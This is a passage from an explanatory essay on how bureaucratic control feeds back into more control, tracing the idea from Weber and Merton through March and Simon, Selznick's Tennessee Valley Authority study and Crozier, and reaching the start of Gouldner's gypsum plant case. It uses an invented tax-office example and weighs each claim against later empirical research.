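# Vicious circles of bureaucratic control, from Merton to Crozier

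## What a vicious circle of control is

A vicious circle of control is a loop in which control over people's work causes failures and the people in charge respond with more control. A small group of sociologists developed the idea between 1940 and 1964, largely from studies of public agencies and factories. They used it to explain why organizations that run on written rules so often add rules when the existing ones work badly.

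An invented case shows the pattern. A tax office pays refunds to anyone who sends in a form with the taxpayer's signature. A widow applies for her late husband's refund. The form lacks his signature, so the clerk sends it back, and she complains to head office. Head office adds a paragraph to the instructions allowing a surviving spouse to sign if the form comes with a death certificate and a supervisor's countersignature. The new paragraph doesn't cover the next applicant, who is a son, or another whose death certificate is in Portuguese. The supervisor falls behind on countersigning, and refunds that used to take two weeks take six. After more complaints, head office adds paragraphs on sons and translations, sets a deadline for supervisors, and requires a monthly report to prove that they have met it.

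In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described the general pattern. When a rule prevents staff from dealing properly with a case, the failure creates pressure to make the rule "more complete, more precise, and more binding" rather than to abandon it.

Head office could instead have asked why a refund needs a signature at all, found that the money goes to a bank account already on file, and dropped the requirement. Complaints would have fallen, leaving less reason to write more rules. Both versions are feedback loops, meaning chains of causes that return to their starting point. A balancing loop reduces the original change, as when complaints lead to a simpler rule and then to fewer complaints. A reinforcing loop enlarges the original change, as when complaints lead to a longer rule and then to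 more complaints.

A reinforcing loop can run in either direction. If head office struck out a paragraph, the clerks made fewer mistakes, and head office took the improvement as a reason to strike out another, the same loop would be running in reverse. The loop can also produce an outcome that nobody wanted. Head office meant each of its additions as a correction, and the paragraph on death certificates does solve the widow's problem. That paragraph feeds a reinforcing loop only if the delays and new exceptions it brings outweigh the complaints it removes. In a real organization this net effect can be hard to judge, because the files don't record the complaints that a rule prevented.

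Crozier built his definition of bureaucracy on the same contrast. In a normal organization, he argued, information about errors flows back and obliges people to correct them. He called an organization "bureaucratic" when this process works badly, so that the organization cannot learn from its mistakes. He was using the word in its everyday, pejorative sense. Sociologists more often follow Max Weber and use it neutrally, for an organization run through written rules, defined offices and a hierarchy.

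### Weber's ideal type

Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, described bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a description made deliberately purer than any real case so that a historian can compare actual armies, churches, ministries and firms with it. "Ideal" does not imply approval here. The encyclopedia entry *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) warns against reading the model as a guideline for designing an administration today, and notes that critics have also called it empirically inaccurate.

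In *Bureaucracy*, published after his death, Weber (1921) describes a modern organization as one that divides its regular work into fixed official duties. Each office has stable authority to give the commands its duties require, and rules strictly limit the means of coercion an official may use. Higher offices supervise lower ones but may not simply take over their work, and a person who dislikes a decision can appeal it to a higher office by a regulated route. Officials work from written files and keep the organization's money and equipment separate from their own.

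Officials work under general rules that they can learn, and knowing these rules is a technical skill in itself. Weber concluded that when the law gives an agency power over some matter, the agency may regulate it only through rules for whole classes of cases, not through a separate command for each person. He contrasted this with older forms of rule, in which a lord granted individual privileges and favors. The inflexibility leads the widow to complain, but it also stops a clerk from refunding his friends first.

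The same generality applies to appointments. Officials qualify through training and, typically, examinations, and a superior appoints them. In the longer text of the chapter, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber explained that elected officials do not fully fit the type because they owe their position to voters or party bosses and so stand partly outside the chain of command. Appointed officials normally hold office for life, draw a salary fixed by rank and perhaps by length of service, and expect to climb a ladder of posts. Weber added that the average official would like promotion to follow mechanically from seniority or examination grades.

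Weber thought this arrangement efficient. A fully developed bureaucracy, he wrote, compares with other organizations as the machine compares with production by hand. He listed precision, speed, unambiguity, continuity, strict subordination and lower material and personal costs among its advantages. He argued mostly by comparison. Administration by notables was slow and not very uniform because these local dignitaries governed as an unpaid sideline, and committees suffered friction and delay because their members' views collided. In his view, trained, salaried, full-time officials who follow calculable rules "without regard for persons" outperform both, and a market economy especially rewards their speed and predictability.

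Weber's claim of superiority compares bureaucracy with its historical alternatives. A reader can accept the whole comparison and still doubt that a bureaucracy with four hundred rules would do better with one more. Weber conceded in a parenthesis that the apparatus creates definite impediments to handling business in the way that best suits an individual case, but he set the point aside as outside his subject. He had political worries too. In a 1909 debate in Vienna, printed as *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, he warned his colleagues against the spread of bureaucracy through German society, while calling its technical superiority as clear as that of machine tools over manual work.

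### How the loop came into view

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton took up the matter that Weber had put in a parenthesis, starting with his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People act to bring about a result, but their actions also have results they did not foresee, some of which may work against the original purpose. The six-week wait for refunds in the tax office is an unanticipated consequence of the countersignature, but a loop forms only if somebody responds to the delay with another control.

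Five works carried the idea from there to the vicious circle:

- Merton's essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) argued that officials under pressure to be reliable come to treat the rules as ends in themselves.
- Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a showpiece agency of Roosevelt's New Deal, showed specialized units drifting toward aims of their own.
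- Alvin Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) argued that impersonal rules ease the tensions of close supervision while preserving the low motivation that makes supervision seem necessary.
- James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) reviewed theories of bureaucracy as part of a general account of what motivates people in organizations, and set the models of Merton, Selznick and Gouldner side by side.
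- Crozier's *Le Phénomène bureaucratique* (1963, in English 1964) used two French state organizations to show how impersonal rules, centralized decisions and isolated ranks sustain one another.

Merton's essay, the earliest of these, does not describe the full loop. In the version reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton 1957), he complains that Weber attended almost exclusively to what bureaucracy attains, then summarizes his own argument in four steps. These run from the demand for reliable conduct to inefficiency in particular cases, but no step leads from the inefficiency back to new rules. Crozier supplied that step, which he considered "implicitly" present. In his reading, rigid conduct and quarrels with the public strengthen the felt need for control and regulation, so the model's unwanted results reinforce it. In a footnote he credited March and Simon with first pointing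 out this implication, and claimed only the image of the "vicious circle" as his own. Another footnote acknowledges that his account of Selznick, in which the narrowness of experts produces a call for still more specialization, also follows March and Simon's scheme. Crozier had less to add to Gouldner's account, in which rules already perpetuate the tensions that give rise to them.

March and Simon's method may explain why they noticed what Merton had not stated. A summary of their book in Spanish, *Organizaciones* (1962), describes how they broke theories down into propositions in which one variable depends on another, for instance that rigid behavior makes an individual's actions easier to defend. Once an argument is broken down this way, anyone can put the propositions in order and check whether the last one leads back to the first.

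Classical management theory, above all Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" with its time studies and bonuses, treated the employee as a simple machine that gives one predictable response to each instruction. *Organizaciones* traces the trouble to this view, reporting that under certain circumstances, treating an organization this way produces results the theory did not foresee. Crozier added that people resist the mechanical model, and that their resistance tends to make their superiors rely on it more. But he thought "resistance" made employees seem too passive. In his own version, they use the system's failures to improve their position in a struggle for power.

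### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the vicious circle tend to treat three claims as one: that control has harmful effects, that these effects lead to more control, and that the process escalates. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

The claim that control has costs is the most studied of the three, and the findings conflict. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, described research divided over how formal rules affect employees. In one view, rules stifle creativity and leave people dissatisfied and unmotivated. In the other, rules give needed guidance and clarify responsibilities, which relieves stress and helps people to be effective. Adler and Borys proposed to partly reconcile these views by distinguishing between types of bureaucracy. *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, a later article by Adler, reports that some recent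 research, developing an idea Gouldner had outlined, finds the view of bureaucracy as an "iron cage" too pessimistic. It is therefore more accurate to say that some controls have costs for some people.

A control can have real drawbacks without setting off a vicious circle. A bank may know that requiring two signatures on large transfers annoys its staff and delays its customers, and decide that the protection against fraud is worth it. The annoyance and delays then continue at much the same level each year and cause nothing further.

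Problems caused by control lead to more control only if someone with authority notices the failure and chooses a new control over other responses, such as dropping the rule, training the staff, giving the clerk discretion or putting up with the complaints. Crozier explained why that choice was likely in the organizations he studied. The people who decide sit far from the work, and their only tools are more elaborate rules and further centralization. Staff lower down do not push for less control, because rigidity also protects them. In a Paris office he called the Clerical Agency, groups with no say in the decisions affecting them grew so frustrated that their superiors no longer felt secure enough to face them. Decisions then moved up a level, to people who would not have to meet those affected. This eased the tension, but the frustration and the pressure to centralize continued.

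To find evidence for this link, researchers have to observe what managers do after something goes wrong. Even a well-designed survey showing that closely supervised workers are unhappy is evidence about the harms of control, but not about how managers respond.

Escalation is an even stronger claim, and writers in this literature were wary of it. Crozier raised two "naive questions" about Merton's theory. He asked why people keep to a model that does not bring the desired results, and why the organization does not get steadily worse if failure brings control and control brings failure. He answered that the circles are relatively stable, and that failures strengthen them only within a certain margin, beyond which the organization has to change, usually through a crisis.

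A reinforcing loop can stay within bounds. Suppose ten new rules cause enough trouble that an office adds five more, those five lead to two or three more, and so on, with each round half the size of the one before. The office ends up with about twenty new rules instead of the ten it planned, so the loop doubles the original change and then stops. If ten rules led to twelve more, and those twelve to more than fourteen, growth would continue until something outside the loop stopped it. Both cases are vicious circles in the sense that control leads to more control, but only the second is escalating.

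An observer cannot tell from a growing rulebook alone which of the two is present, or whether there is a loop at all. Weber explained the growth of bureaucracy by the growth of its tasks, without any vicious circle. These tasks included standing armies and the public finances to pay for them, policing, social welfare, railways and the telegraph. An agency that takes over pensions will need pension rules even if all its existing rules worked well. To show escalation, a researcher has to trace new controls to failures that earlier controls caused, and show that each round adds more controls than the last.

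## How following rules becomes an end in itself

In his 1940 essay, Merton looks for the costs of control in how officials come to feel about their rules. He was interested in the clerk who comes to see an unsigned form as wrong in itself, whatever the signature was for. The clerk who sent back the widow's form may instead have had no choice. The first of Merton's four steps is the demand for reliable conduct.

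A bureaucracy works only if its staff behave reliably, treating like cases alike whoever is at the desk. That takes discipline, and Merton thought discipline holds only where strong feelings support it. Officials have to be devoted to their duties, keenly aware of the limits of their authority, and methodical about routine.

Organizations instill more devotion to rules than the work requires. Merton compared the surplus to the "margin of safety" that an engineer allows when designing the supports of a bridge. A tax office can tolerate a few unchecked signatures, but it still does better to make its clerks uneasy about ever skipping the check, because some of that unease will wear off on a busy afternoon. Unlike the extra steel in a bridge, which does nothing until a heavy load arrives, extra devotion to a rule affects every case the clerk handles, including those the rule doesn't suit.

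Under this pressure, officials' attachment shifts from the organization's aims to the detailed conduct the rules prescribe. A clerk who first checked signatures to stop fraud comes to check them because that is what a good clerk does. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which people come to treat a rule adopted as a means as an end in itself. A clerk who has forgotten the rule's purpose cannot tell when it has failed.

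This does little harm while cases resemble the ones the drafters had in mind. When an unforeseen case arises, an official who remembers the rule's purpose can look for another way to serve it, but one who treats the rule as absolute can only apply it. Merton concluded that the elements that make a bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in specific instances. His extreme example is the "bureaucratic virtuoso", who never forgets a rule and so cannot help many of his clients. Merton also thought that officials seldom fully see the inadequacy, because the rules have acquired a symbolic meaning for them. If he was right, someone outside the group has to correct it.

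Merton borrowed a related idea, "trained incapacity", from the economist Thorstein Veblen. It means that a skill that worked well in the past becomes a blind spot when conditions change. In an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, a farmer trains chickens to come for food at the sound of a bell, then later rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter. The chickens still want food and do exactly what they learned to do, so they have not confused a means with an end.

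Merton did not separate trained incapacity from the displacement of goals, though the remedies differ. A clerk with a trained incapacity needs to learn that the cases have changed. Learning this would not help much if the clerk's goals have shifted, because he no longer judges the rule by its results.

### The case of Bernt Balchen

Norwegian-born Bernt Balchen piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 he had declared his intention to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Byrd's expedition took him to the Antarctic for part of that time. According to a press report that Merton quotes, the Department of Labor ruled that Balchen had not met the residence requirement and could not receive his citizenship papers.

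The report lists the facts in Balchen's favor. He had traveled on a ship under the American flag, as an invaluable member of an American expedition, to a region that the United States had a claim to because Americans had explored and occupied it. The region was even called Little America. The bureau of naturalization replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would mean intruding on international questions outside its authority. It therefore considered Balchen to have been out of the country.

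A residence requirement presumably exists to show that an applicant has settled. Five years in Chicago are good evidence of that, and the drafters had no reason to consider a pilot on a polar expedition. An official who kept the purpose in mind would have asked whether working for an American expedition had weakened the man's tie to the country, but the bureau asked who owned the part of Antarctica where he had been.

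The case supports only part of Merton's argument. It shows a rule failing in a situation its drafters did not foresee, but the report contains nothing about what the officials felt. An official who found the result absurd but feared a reprimand for exceeding his powers would have written the same letter as one who revered the rule. The officials' stated reason was also respectable, because an office allowed to decide which territory is American in order to help a popular hero could decide it the other way for an applicant it dislikes.

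### Careers, colleagues and clients

Merton attributed officials' devotion to the rules partly to their secure careers, with promotion by seniority and a pension at the end. He thought officials adapt their thoughts and feelings to this prospect, and that the devices that make them conform also make them timid and conservative. A tax clerk who bends a rule for the widow gains nothing by it, and if her claim turns out to be fraudulent, he may lose a promotion he could have had by waiting.

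Promotion by seniority also means that officials hardly compete with one another, so they have little cause for aggression and develop a sense of common destiny. Merton counted this as a benefit, but he noted that a loyal group often defends its own position rather than serving its clients or its elected chiefs. Citing President Lowell of Harvard, he wrote that officials slighted by an elected superior may withhold detailed information, so that he makes errors he has to answer for, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

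Merton thought officials resist change not only out of self-interest but also because they take pride in their craft and resent changes that others impose on it. He found the same pride among pickpockets, who enjoy mastering the difficult theft from the left front trouser pocket despite the risk.

The norm of impersonality also causes trouble, because general rules oblige officials to sort people into categories while each client is convinced that his own case is special. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange, unemployed men collecting insurance payments complained that the clerks were abrupt and acted as their superiors. A dissatisfied customer can leave a private firm but not a public monopoly, and if he appeals to another official, he faces the officials' loyalty to one another. Inside the office, people use epithets such as "favoritism" and "apple-polishing" for anyone who substitutes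 personal relations for impersonal ones.

Merton describes rigid officials and angry clients, but not any way in which the anger makes the officials more rigid.

### How March and Simon closed the loop

Rigid conduct gives superiors the reliability they asked for, so they go on demanding it. In *Organizations*, March and Simon were puzzled that an organization that wants satisfied clients would carry on in the same way while the clients complain. They did not accept "personality" as a sufficient answer, because it does not explain why officials learn and keep a habit that works so badly. They redrew Merton's argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and extended it.

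Their extension rests on the point that rigid behavior is easier to defend. *Organizaciones* explains that this proposition not only relates two variables but also implies that rigidity serves a function for the official, as the heart serves to circulate the blood. If a clerk refuses the widow because he doubts her story, he has to defend his own judgment. If he refuses her because the instructions require a signature, she has to challenge the rule instead, and only someone higher up can change it.

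Angry clients make officials feel a greater need for such a defense, and the easiest one is to apply the rule even more literally, which angers more clients. This reinforcing loop can continue for years in officials' dealings with clients without anyone writing a new rule.

March and Simon also described how an office's failure to serve clients well can lead higher officials to impose more control. Clients who do badly often believe that the office has discriminated against them, particularly in a country that values equal treatment as much as the United States does. They complain of discrimination, and the officials who receive the complaint insist on more uniform conduct. The widow did badly because a rule fitted her case poorly, yet a complaint about unfairness leads head office to demand that clerks apply its rules more strictly.

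| Link in the argument | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Superiors demand reliable conduct, and officials become devoted to rules | Merton |
| Devotion to rules makes officials rigid in unusual cases | Merton |
| Rigid, impersonal treatment angers clients | Merton |
| Rigid conduct makes an official's decisions easier to defend | March and Simon |
| Angry clients make officials feel a greater need for a defense, so they become more rigid | March and Simon |
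| Complaints of unequal treatment lead superiors to demand more reliable conduct | March and Simon |

With these additions, the argument no longer depends on officials loving their rules, because the need to protect themselves would be enough to make them comply. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier likewise held that the old-fashioned clerk who followed instructions to the letter did so partly to protect himself from harsh treatment if he made a mistake, though Crozier went on to treat ritualism as a strategy of the whole peer group. The two motives call for different reforms. An organization whose clerks revere the rules might retrain them or hire other people, but if the clerks are afraid, it would do better to change how it treats honest mistakes.

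### Is there a bureaucratic personality?

If Merton was right about devotion, people who spend their working lives in bureaucracies should become more conformist and warier of change. The American sociologist Melvin Kohn looked for this effect in *Bureaucratic Man* (1971), using a national survey of more than 3,000 men. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* reports that he had already used the survey to study how parents' jobs affect the values they pass on to their children.

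Kohn ranked workplaces by how bureaucratic they were, judging this chiefly by their levels of supervision. Men in the more bureaucratic ones were slightly but consistently more flexible in their thinking, more open to new experience and more inclined to value self-direction. Some of the difference arose because bureaucracies employed better-educated men, but Kohn attributed more of it to the jobs, which were more complex, somewhat better paid and more secure.

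Merton expected a protected job with a pension to make an official timid, but Kohn's results suggest that job security lets men be less afraid of new things. The differences were small, though, and an average over so many occupations could hide a rigid minority among the officials who serve the public.

A later European comparison supports the same conclusion. Racko (2015), in *Values of Bureaucratic Work*, compared 582 senior managers employed in organizations of at least ten people with 93 self-employed managers. They came from Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and France, and had answered a questionnaire on values in the European Social Survey of 2004 or 2010. On one item, they rated how much they resembled a person who thinks it important to do as told and follow rules. The employed managers valued openness to change more than the self-employed did, and valued conformity,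 security and tradition less. Those who had worked longer in bureaucracies valued conformity, security and tradition even less, whereas Merton's theory implies that years of discipline should strengthen these values.

The employed managers also cared more about power and achievement and less about other people's welfare, which fits better with Merton's picture of impersonal officials. Among them, however, those in larger organizations tended to care less about power and achievement and more about others' welfare than those in smaller ones. Racko's sample also differs from the clerks Merton had in mind, since senior managers have more say over rules than the people at the counter. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot rule out that open-minded people choose these careers. The self-employed may also be a cautious comparison group because, as Racko suggests, they have investments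 to protect and customers to please.

A person can welcome change in general and still be attached to rules at work. Barry Bozeman and Hal Rainey came closer to measuring that attachment in *Organizational Rules and the "Bureaucratic Personality"* (1998), which examined whether managers in American public and private organizations wanted more rules or fewer. The private managers were more likely to want additional rules, contrary to the stereotype of government bureaucrats. Crozier had already remarked that many large private organizations had plenty of petty regulation without much ritualism.

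The result counts against the idea that working under many rules makes people like them. It is weaker evidence about how rigidly people apply the rules they have. A manager in a firm with few written procedures may have good reason to want some, and a government manager who is tired of procedures may still follow every one. Other researchers have looked for the bureaucratic personality among public employees since the 1970s but have struggled to find it.

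Merton's broader assumption, that work shapes character, has found more support. Kohn and his colleagues questioned men in 1964 and again in 1974 about their work, including how self-directed it was, meaning how far it required thought and independent judgment, varied from day to day and was free of close supervision. They concluded that self-directed work made men more flexible in their ideas and more self-directed in outlook, while oppressive conditions caused distress. Flexible and self-directed men also moved over time into more responsible jobs, so the influence ran both ways.

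On this evidence, a clerk's outlook depends less on whether there is a rulebook than on whether his own job leaves him anything to decide. The same employer, with the same personnel rules, could therefore have clerks who resemble Merton's official and engineers who do not.

Merton's claim that insiders seldom see where their rules fail also looks too strong, at least for people in charge. In interviews for *Between acceptance and change*, leaders complained of detailed regulation that "misses the point", such as procurement rules that might keep an organization from choosing the best job applicant. One spoke of a "data graveyard" and doubted that anyone used all the documentation the rules required. Several also valued bureaucratic procedures for giving them structure and clarity and for helping to show how their organizations spent public money. Leaders can probably speak more freely than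 a clerk at a counter. But they were judging the rules by results, which Merton's official can no longer do. Even so, a person who sees that a rule fails may find it safest to apply it.

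## How delegation pulls an organization's goals apart

Superiors who want more control over the work can hand part of it to people who know it better instead of writing more rules. Philip Selznick thought this too could lead an organization away from its aims. Suppose the tax office sets up a special unit for dead taxpayers' refunds. Its staff learn inheritance law and soon settle claims in a day that used to take weeks. They also come to care about having enough claims to work on. When head office proposes a one-page form that would let most widows bypass the unit, its staff raise legal objections, some of which may be sound.

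Selznick had sketched the idea in a 1943 article, *An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy*. He argued that agents' interests come to differ from those of whoever they work for. The result is goal divergence, in which an organization's units drift toward aims of their own. This can happen in good faith, since the staff of the new unit may sincerely believe that widows are safer in expert hands.

### March and Simon's diagram

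March and Simon drew Selznick's argument as a diagram with a favorable branch and a harmful one. Both begin when leaders who want more control delegate authority. On the favorable branch, people who do one kind of work are trained in it and become better at it, which brings the organization closer to its goals. The leaders see that delegation has worked, so they delegate more.

The harmful branch has more steps:

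1. Delegation divides the organization into departments, and each needs staff, money and work to survive.
2. Employees' prospects come to depend on their own department's success, so the departments' interests diverge.
3. The departments come into conflict.
4. Everyday decisions depend more on what helps a department in that conflict and less on what the whole organization needs.
5. Results fall further short of the organization's goals, and the leaders respond by delegating more.

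Training connects the two branches. A clerk who has spent three years on inheritance law is expensive to replace and of little use elsewhere, so she stays in her unit and her interests become tied to it. Training therefore improves the unit's results but also strengthens its separate aims.

March and Simon added two smaller loops that make goals diverge further. In the first, departments justify their demands by appealing to the organization's official aims, and their own members come to believe the argument. In the second, daily decisions set precedents. After the unit has asked for a death certificate a few hundred times, the staff ask out of habit and no longer consider whether the document is worth the delay.

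In this diagram, both success and failure lead to more delegation. March and Simon wondered why leaders do not learn from the failures. Their answer was that managers who think of an organization as a machine see delegation as the correct response to poor results and do not consider others. Since delegation can grow after success as well as failure, forty specialized departments are no better evidence of a vicious circle than a growing rulebook is.

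Delegation does less harm when employees have adopted the whole organization's goals as their own, and when those goals are "operational", meaning that people can observe whether they are meeting them. For example, head office can check whether its units pay valid refunds within fourteen days. But if it asks them only to treat taxpayers fairly, each unit can define fairness in the way that suits it.

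### What Selznick saw in the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams for navigation, flood control and electric power. Caughey and Chatfield recount in *TVA Liberals* that President Roosevelt hoped for a broader, single plan joining industry, farming, forestry and flood prevention in a region where income per person was less than half the national average. Private utilities fought the agency in the courts, and it grew very little in its first few years, so it badly needed local support.

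The TVA promised to work through local institutions instead of directing the valley from Washington, and called this its "grass roots" approach. Selznick studied the approach for his doctorate in the early 1940s, interviewing staff and reading the agency's files.

Harcourt Morgan, a former dean of agriculture and university president, was one of the three directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and took charge of its farm business, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*. Under Morgan, the TVA handed most of the farm program to the land-grant colleges, state institutions that sent "county agents" out to advise farmers. The TVA made fertilizer at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, and the agents arranged for farmers to try it on their own land. This was a sensible way to begin, because the colleges already had people in the counties whom farmers knew, while the TVA would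 have had to hire and train a rival staff.

But the county agents also had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented established farmers. Selznick found that the program helped landowners more than tenants and sharecroppers, and that it left out the land-grant colleges for Black students.

The colleges' influence extended well beyond fertilizer. Many of the TVA's agricultural staff came from the colleges and sided with them in disputes. These staff resisted cooperating with the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor farmers and tenants, and with the Soil Conservation Service, which wanted farmers to organize conservation districts. The Farm Bureau was at odds with both agencies nationally.

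The agricultural staff also clashed with colleagues in forestry and recreation over the land around the new reservoirs. The TVA first planned to buy a wide strip along the shore and keep it in public ownership. The agriculturists wanted as much land as possible to stay in private farming, and the agency switched to buying as little as it could. This dispute is the study's clearest case of one unit's aims changing what the whole organization did.

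Selznick saw this as an exchange. The TVA gained influential defenders for its power program, which mattered most to its survival. In return, it gave up some of its conservation aims and much of its chance to help the valley's poorest farmers.

The study supports the middle of March and Simon's diagram much better than the end. Selznick documented delegation, diverging interests, conflict between departments and altered decisions. He did not show the TVA's leaders responding to disappointing results by delegating still more, the step that would close the loop. The colleges and the Farm Bureau had their interests long before the TVA existed, so delegation let those interests influence the TVA but did not create them. Crozier's summary in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* allows for this, since he describes outside economic pressures converging with the experts' own policies.

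### Co-optation and official doctrine

Selznick also asked what holds an organization together under these pressures. Crozier considered this Selznick's most original contribution. Selznick found two devices at the TVA that limited conflict, though each had drawbacks.

One was co-optation, in which an organization brings people who could threaten it into its own decision-making. He distinguished formal from informal co-optation, and *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) argues that later researchers have made too little use of the distinction. Formal co-optation gives outsiders a visible role and some of the administrative burden, but "without an actual transfer of power". At the TVA, farmers who tried the fertilizer joined county associations that the county agents largely ran. Informal co-optation does share power, but the organization keeps it quiet because yielding to a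 pressure group looks illegitimate. The colleges had this kind of hold over farm policy, which would not have appeared on a chart of the TVA's committees.

Informal co-optation calms opponents by letting them change the policy. It reduced the danger to the TVA from outside but left the agricultural program at odds with the agency's wider aims, perhaps permanently, because the TVA could no longer correct the program without losing its allies.

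The other device was the grass-roots doctrine. Staff at every level learned it, and it gave engineers, foresters and farm advisers a common loyalty. It was also vague, so the agriculturists could appeal to it whenever anyone questioned their arrangement with the colleges. Overruling a local institution would have betrayed the principle that everyone at the TVA professed, and this protected the agency's most independent department from review. It would have been harder for the agriculturists to defend the arrangement by appealing to a goal that staff could have checked, such as the share of fertilizer going to tenant farmers.

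Crozier objected that Selznick treated power and participation only as ways to contain the trouble. Crozier thought they also caused it. His own theory emphasizes the power of experts in organizations where rules determine almost everything else.

### Was there an original goal to lose?

A researcher can't show that an agency strayed from its goals without knowing what they were, and the TVA's directors disagreed about them. Caughey and Chatfield describe a conflict over the agency's scope and priorities that lasted until the late 1930s. Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. David Lilienthal, the director in charge of power, then led the agency away from comprehensive regional planning and toward farm extension and, above all, electricity. Some of what Selznick called a deflection of goals may simply have been one side winning this argument.

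Colignon goes further in *Power Plays*, retelling the TVA's early history as a political struggle driven by the Depression, New Deal conflicts and the maneuvers of a network of policymakers. If he is right, delegating farm policy to the colleges was itself an outcome of that struggle, and taking the work back would not have restored a common purpose, because there had never been one.

The sociologist Egon Bittner made a related objection in *The Concept of Organization*. He pointed out that Selznick kept Weber's picture of formal organization intact as a description of an ideal state, then treated what people actually did as a source of tension with it. Bittner saw the official design as one more thing that people in the organization use, which fairly describes what the agriculturists did with "grass roots".

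The TVA and the colleges also defended the agricultural program on its merits, arguing that many valley farmers were so poor that conserving their soil would achieve little unless their incomes rose too. And they kept conservation districts out of the valley only for a time. Every valley county in Alabama eventually had one, as did some counties in Tennessee and North Carolina.

It is harder to say whether the TVA needed the bargain. Caughey and Chatfield compared its territory with otherwise similar parts of the South from the 1930s to the 1960s. The Republican share of the presidential vote grew in both, but it lagged by one to six percentage points in the TVA area. The area's House members hardly moved to the right on economic issues, while other Southern Democrats moved far to the right.

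These effects appeared only in the 1940s, when most of the area first received TVA power. They peaked in the 1950s, when federal transfers to the agency were about $750 per household in its service area, roughly a tenth of average household income. The difference in voting began to fade after Congress largely cut off the subsidies in 1959 and was gone by 1968.

The timing suggests that electricity and federal money did more than the colleges to win over ordinary voters. The early bargain may still have been justified, because in 1934 the TVA faced lawsuits, had few customers, and could not wait ten years for public support. The case for keeping the same concessions in 1945 is weaker, because by then the agency had many supporters of its own.

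Nobody has a good figure for what the divergence cost, partly because economists disagree about what the TVA achieved overall. Caughey and Chatfield cite Carl Kitchens, who found that the TVA had little effect on Southern economic growth. They also cite Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti, who found a temporary rise in farm employment and a lasting one in manufacturing, offset by costs to the rest of the country.

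### Do specialists see only their own department's problems?

A single agency with unusual enemies is weak evidence for a general theory. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon tested one part of the theory in *Selective Perception* (1958) by asking whether managers mainly notice problems that belong to their own department.

The subjects were 23 executives from one large manufacturing company who were attending a training course. Each read a long case study of a steel firm and wrote down the most important problem facing it, the one a new president should deal with first. The instructor had reminded them during the course to think like the head of a company.

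Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. If department made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in thirty. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the firm's organization, compared with four of the other 18. For three accountants, daily tasks predicted their answers better than their department did. They were among the five people outside sales who named a sales problem, and their work involved analyzing which products made money.

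Dearborn and Simon's experiment became well known, but later research has narrowed its conclusion considerably. In *Selectivity and selective perception*, James Walsh took account of managers' whole work histories, not just their current departments, and found them much less blinkered than the experiment had led people to expect.

Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both studies systematically and traced the disagreement largely to differences in procedure. Managers perceive more broadly when researchers encourage them to identify more problems. Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one, so a sales executive who saw four problems and ranked sales first would have looked the same as one who saw only sales. Beyer and colleagues did find some effect of experience, but experience in one area tended to go more with overlooking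 certain problems than with noticing problems in that area.

Results from top executives at work are also mixed. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that the area executives had worked in affected which changes they perceived in their organization's effectiveness, but not which changes they perceived in its environment.

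So the idea that specialists cannot see past their own work seems too strong. But Selznick's argument does not depend on it, because a manager can understand the whole company's position and still fight for her department's budget. The executives in these experiments had nothing to lose. To test the argument about interests, researchers would have to watch what managers do when the best choice for the organization would shrink their own unit, as the one-page form would have done in the tax office.

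## How close supervision produces minimum performance

Rules can also go wrong among people who feel no devotion to them and have no department to defend. Suppose the tax office tells each clerk to process at least twenty forms a day. A clerk who used to process thirty, without knowing how many would have been enough, now knows that twenty is the minimum acceptable behavior, the least she can do without breaking a rule.

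Suppose an office has ten clerks, eight who process thirty forms a day and two who process fifteen, for a total of 270. A rule requiring at least twenty forms a day brings the two slow clerks up to twenty, a gain of ten forms. If one of the faster clerks drops to twenty, that gain is lost, and if all eight do, the office processes only 200 forms a day. The outcome depends on how many clerks had been working hard for reasons of their own, and on whether those reasons still motivate them under the rule.

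Alvin Gouldner, a student of Merton's, made this possibility part of a loop. Supervisors who see people doing the minimum watch them more closely, which causes resentment, and managers turn to rules to ease it. Gouldner developed the argument from a study of a gypsum mine and the surface plant that made the rock into wallboard.

### A gypsum plant under two managers

The plant was in upstate New York, in a town of about 700 people that Gouldner called Oscar Center. He also invented names for the company and the people in his books. Chriss (2001), in *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University*, recounts that Gouldner was teaching at the University of Buffalo at the time and that Maurice Stein, an undergraduate there, did much of the fieldwork. The researchers observed the plant for long periods, read company documents and interviewed employees. The study became Gouldner's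 doctoral dissertation, then *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* and a companion book, *Wildcat Strike* (1954).

Generations of local families had worked at the plant, and one worker compared it to "one big happy family". Supervisors seldom enforced the rules on lunch breaks or punching the time clock. They were lenient about lateness and absence, and might ignore it when a man "borrowed" a tool. Injured workers could recuperate in the sample room. Gouldner called this way of running the plant the "indulgency pattern". Managers got cooperation and loyalty in return for their leniency.

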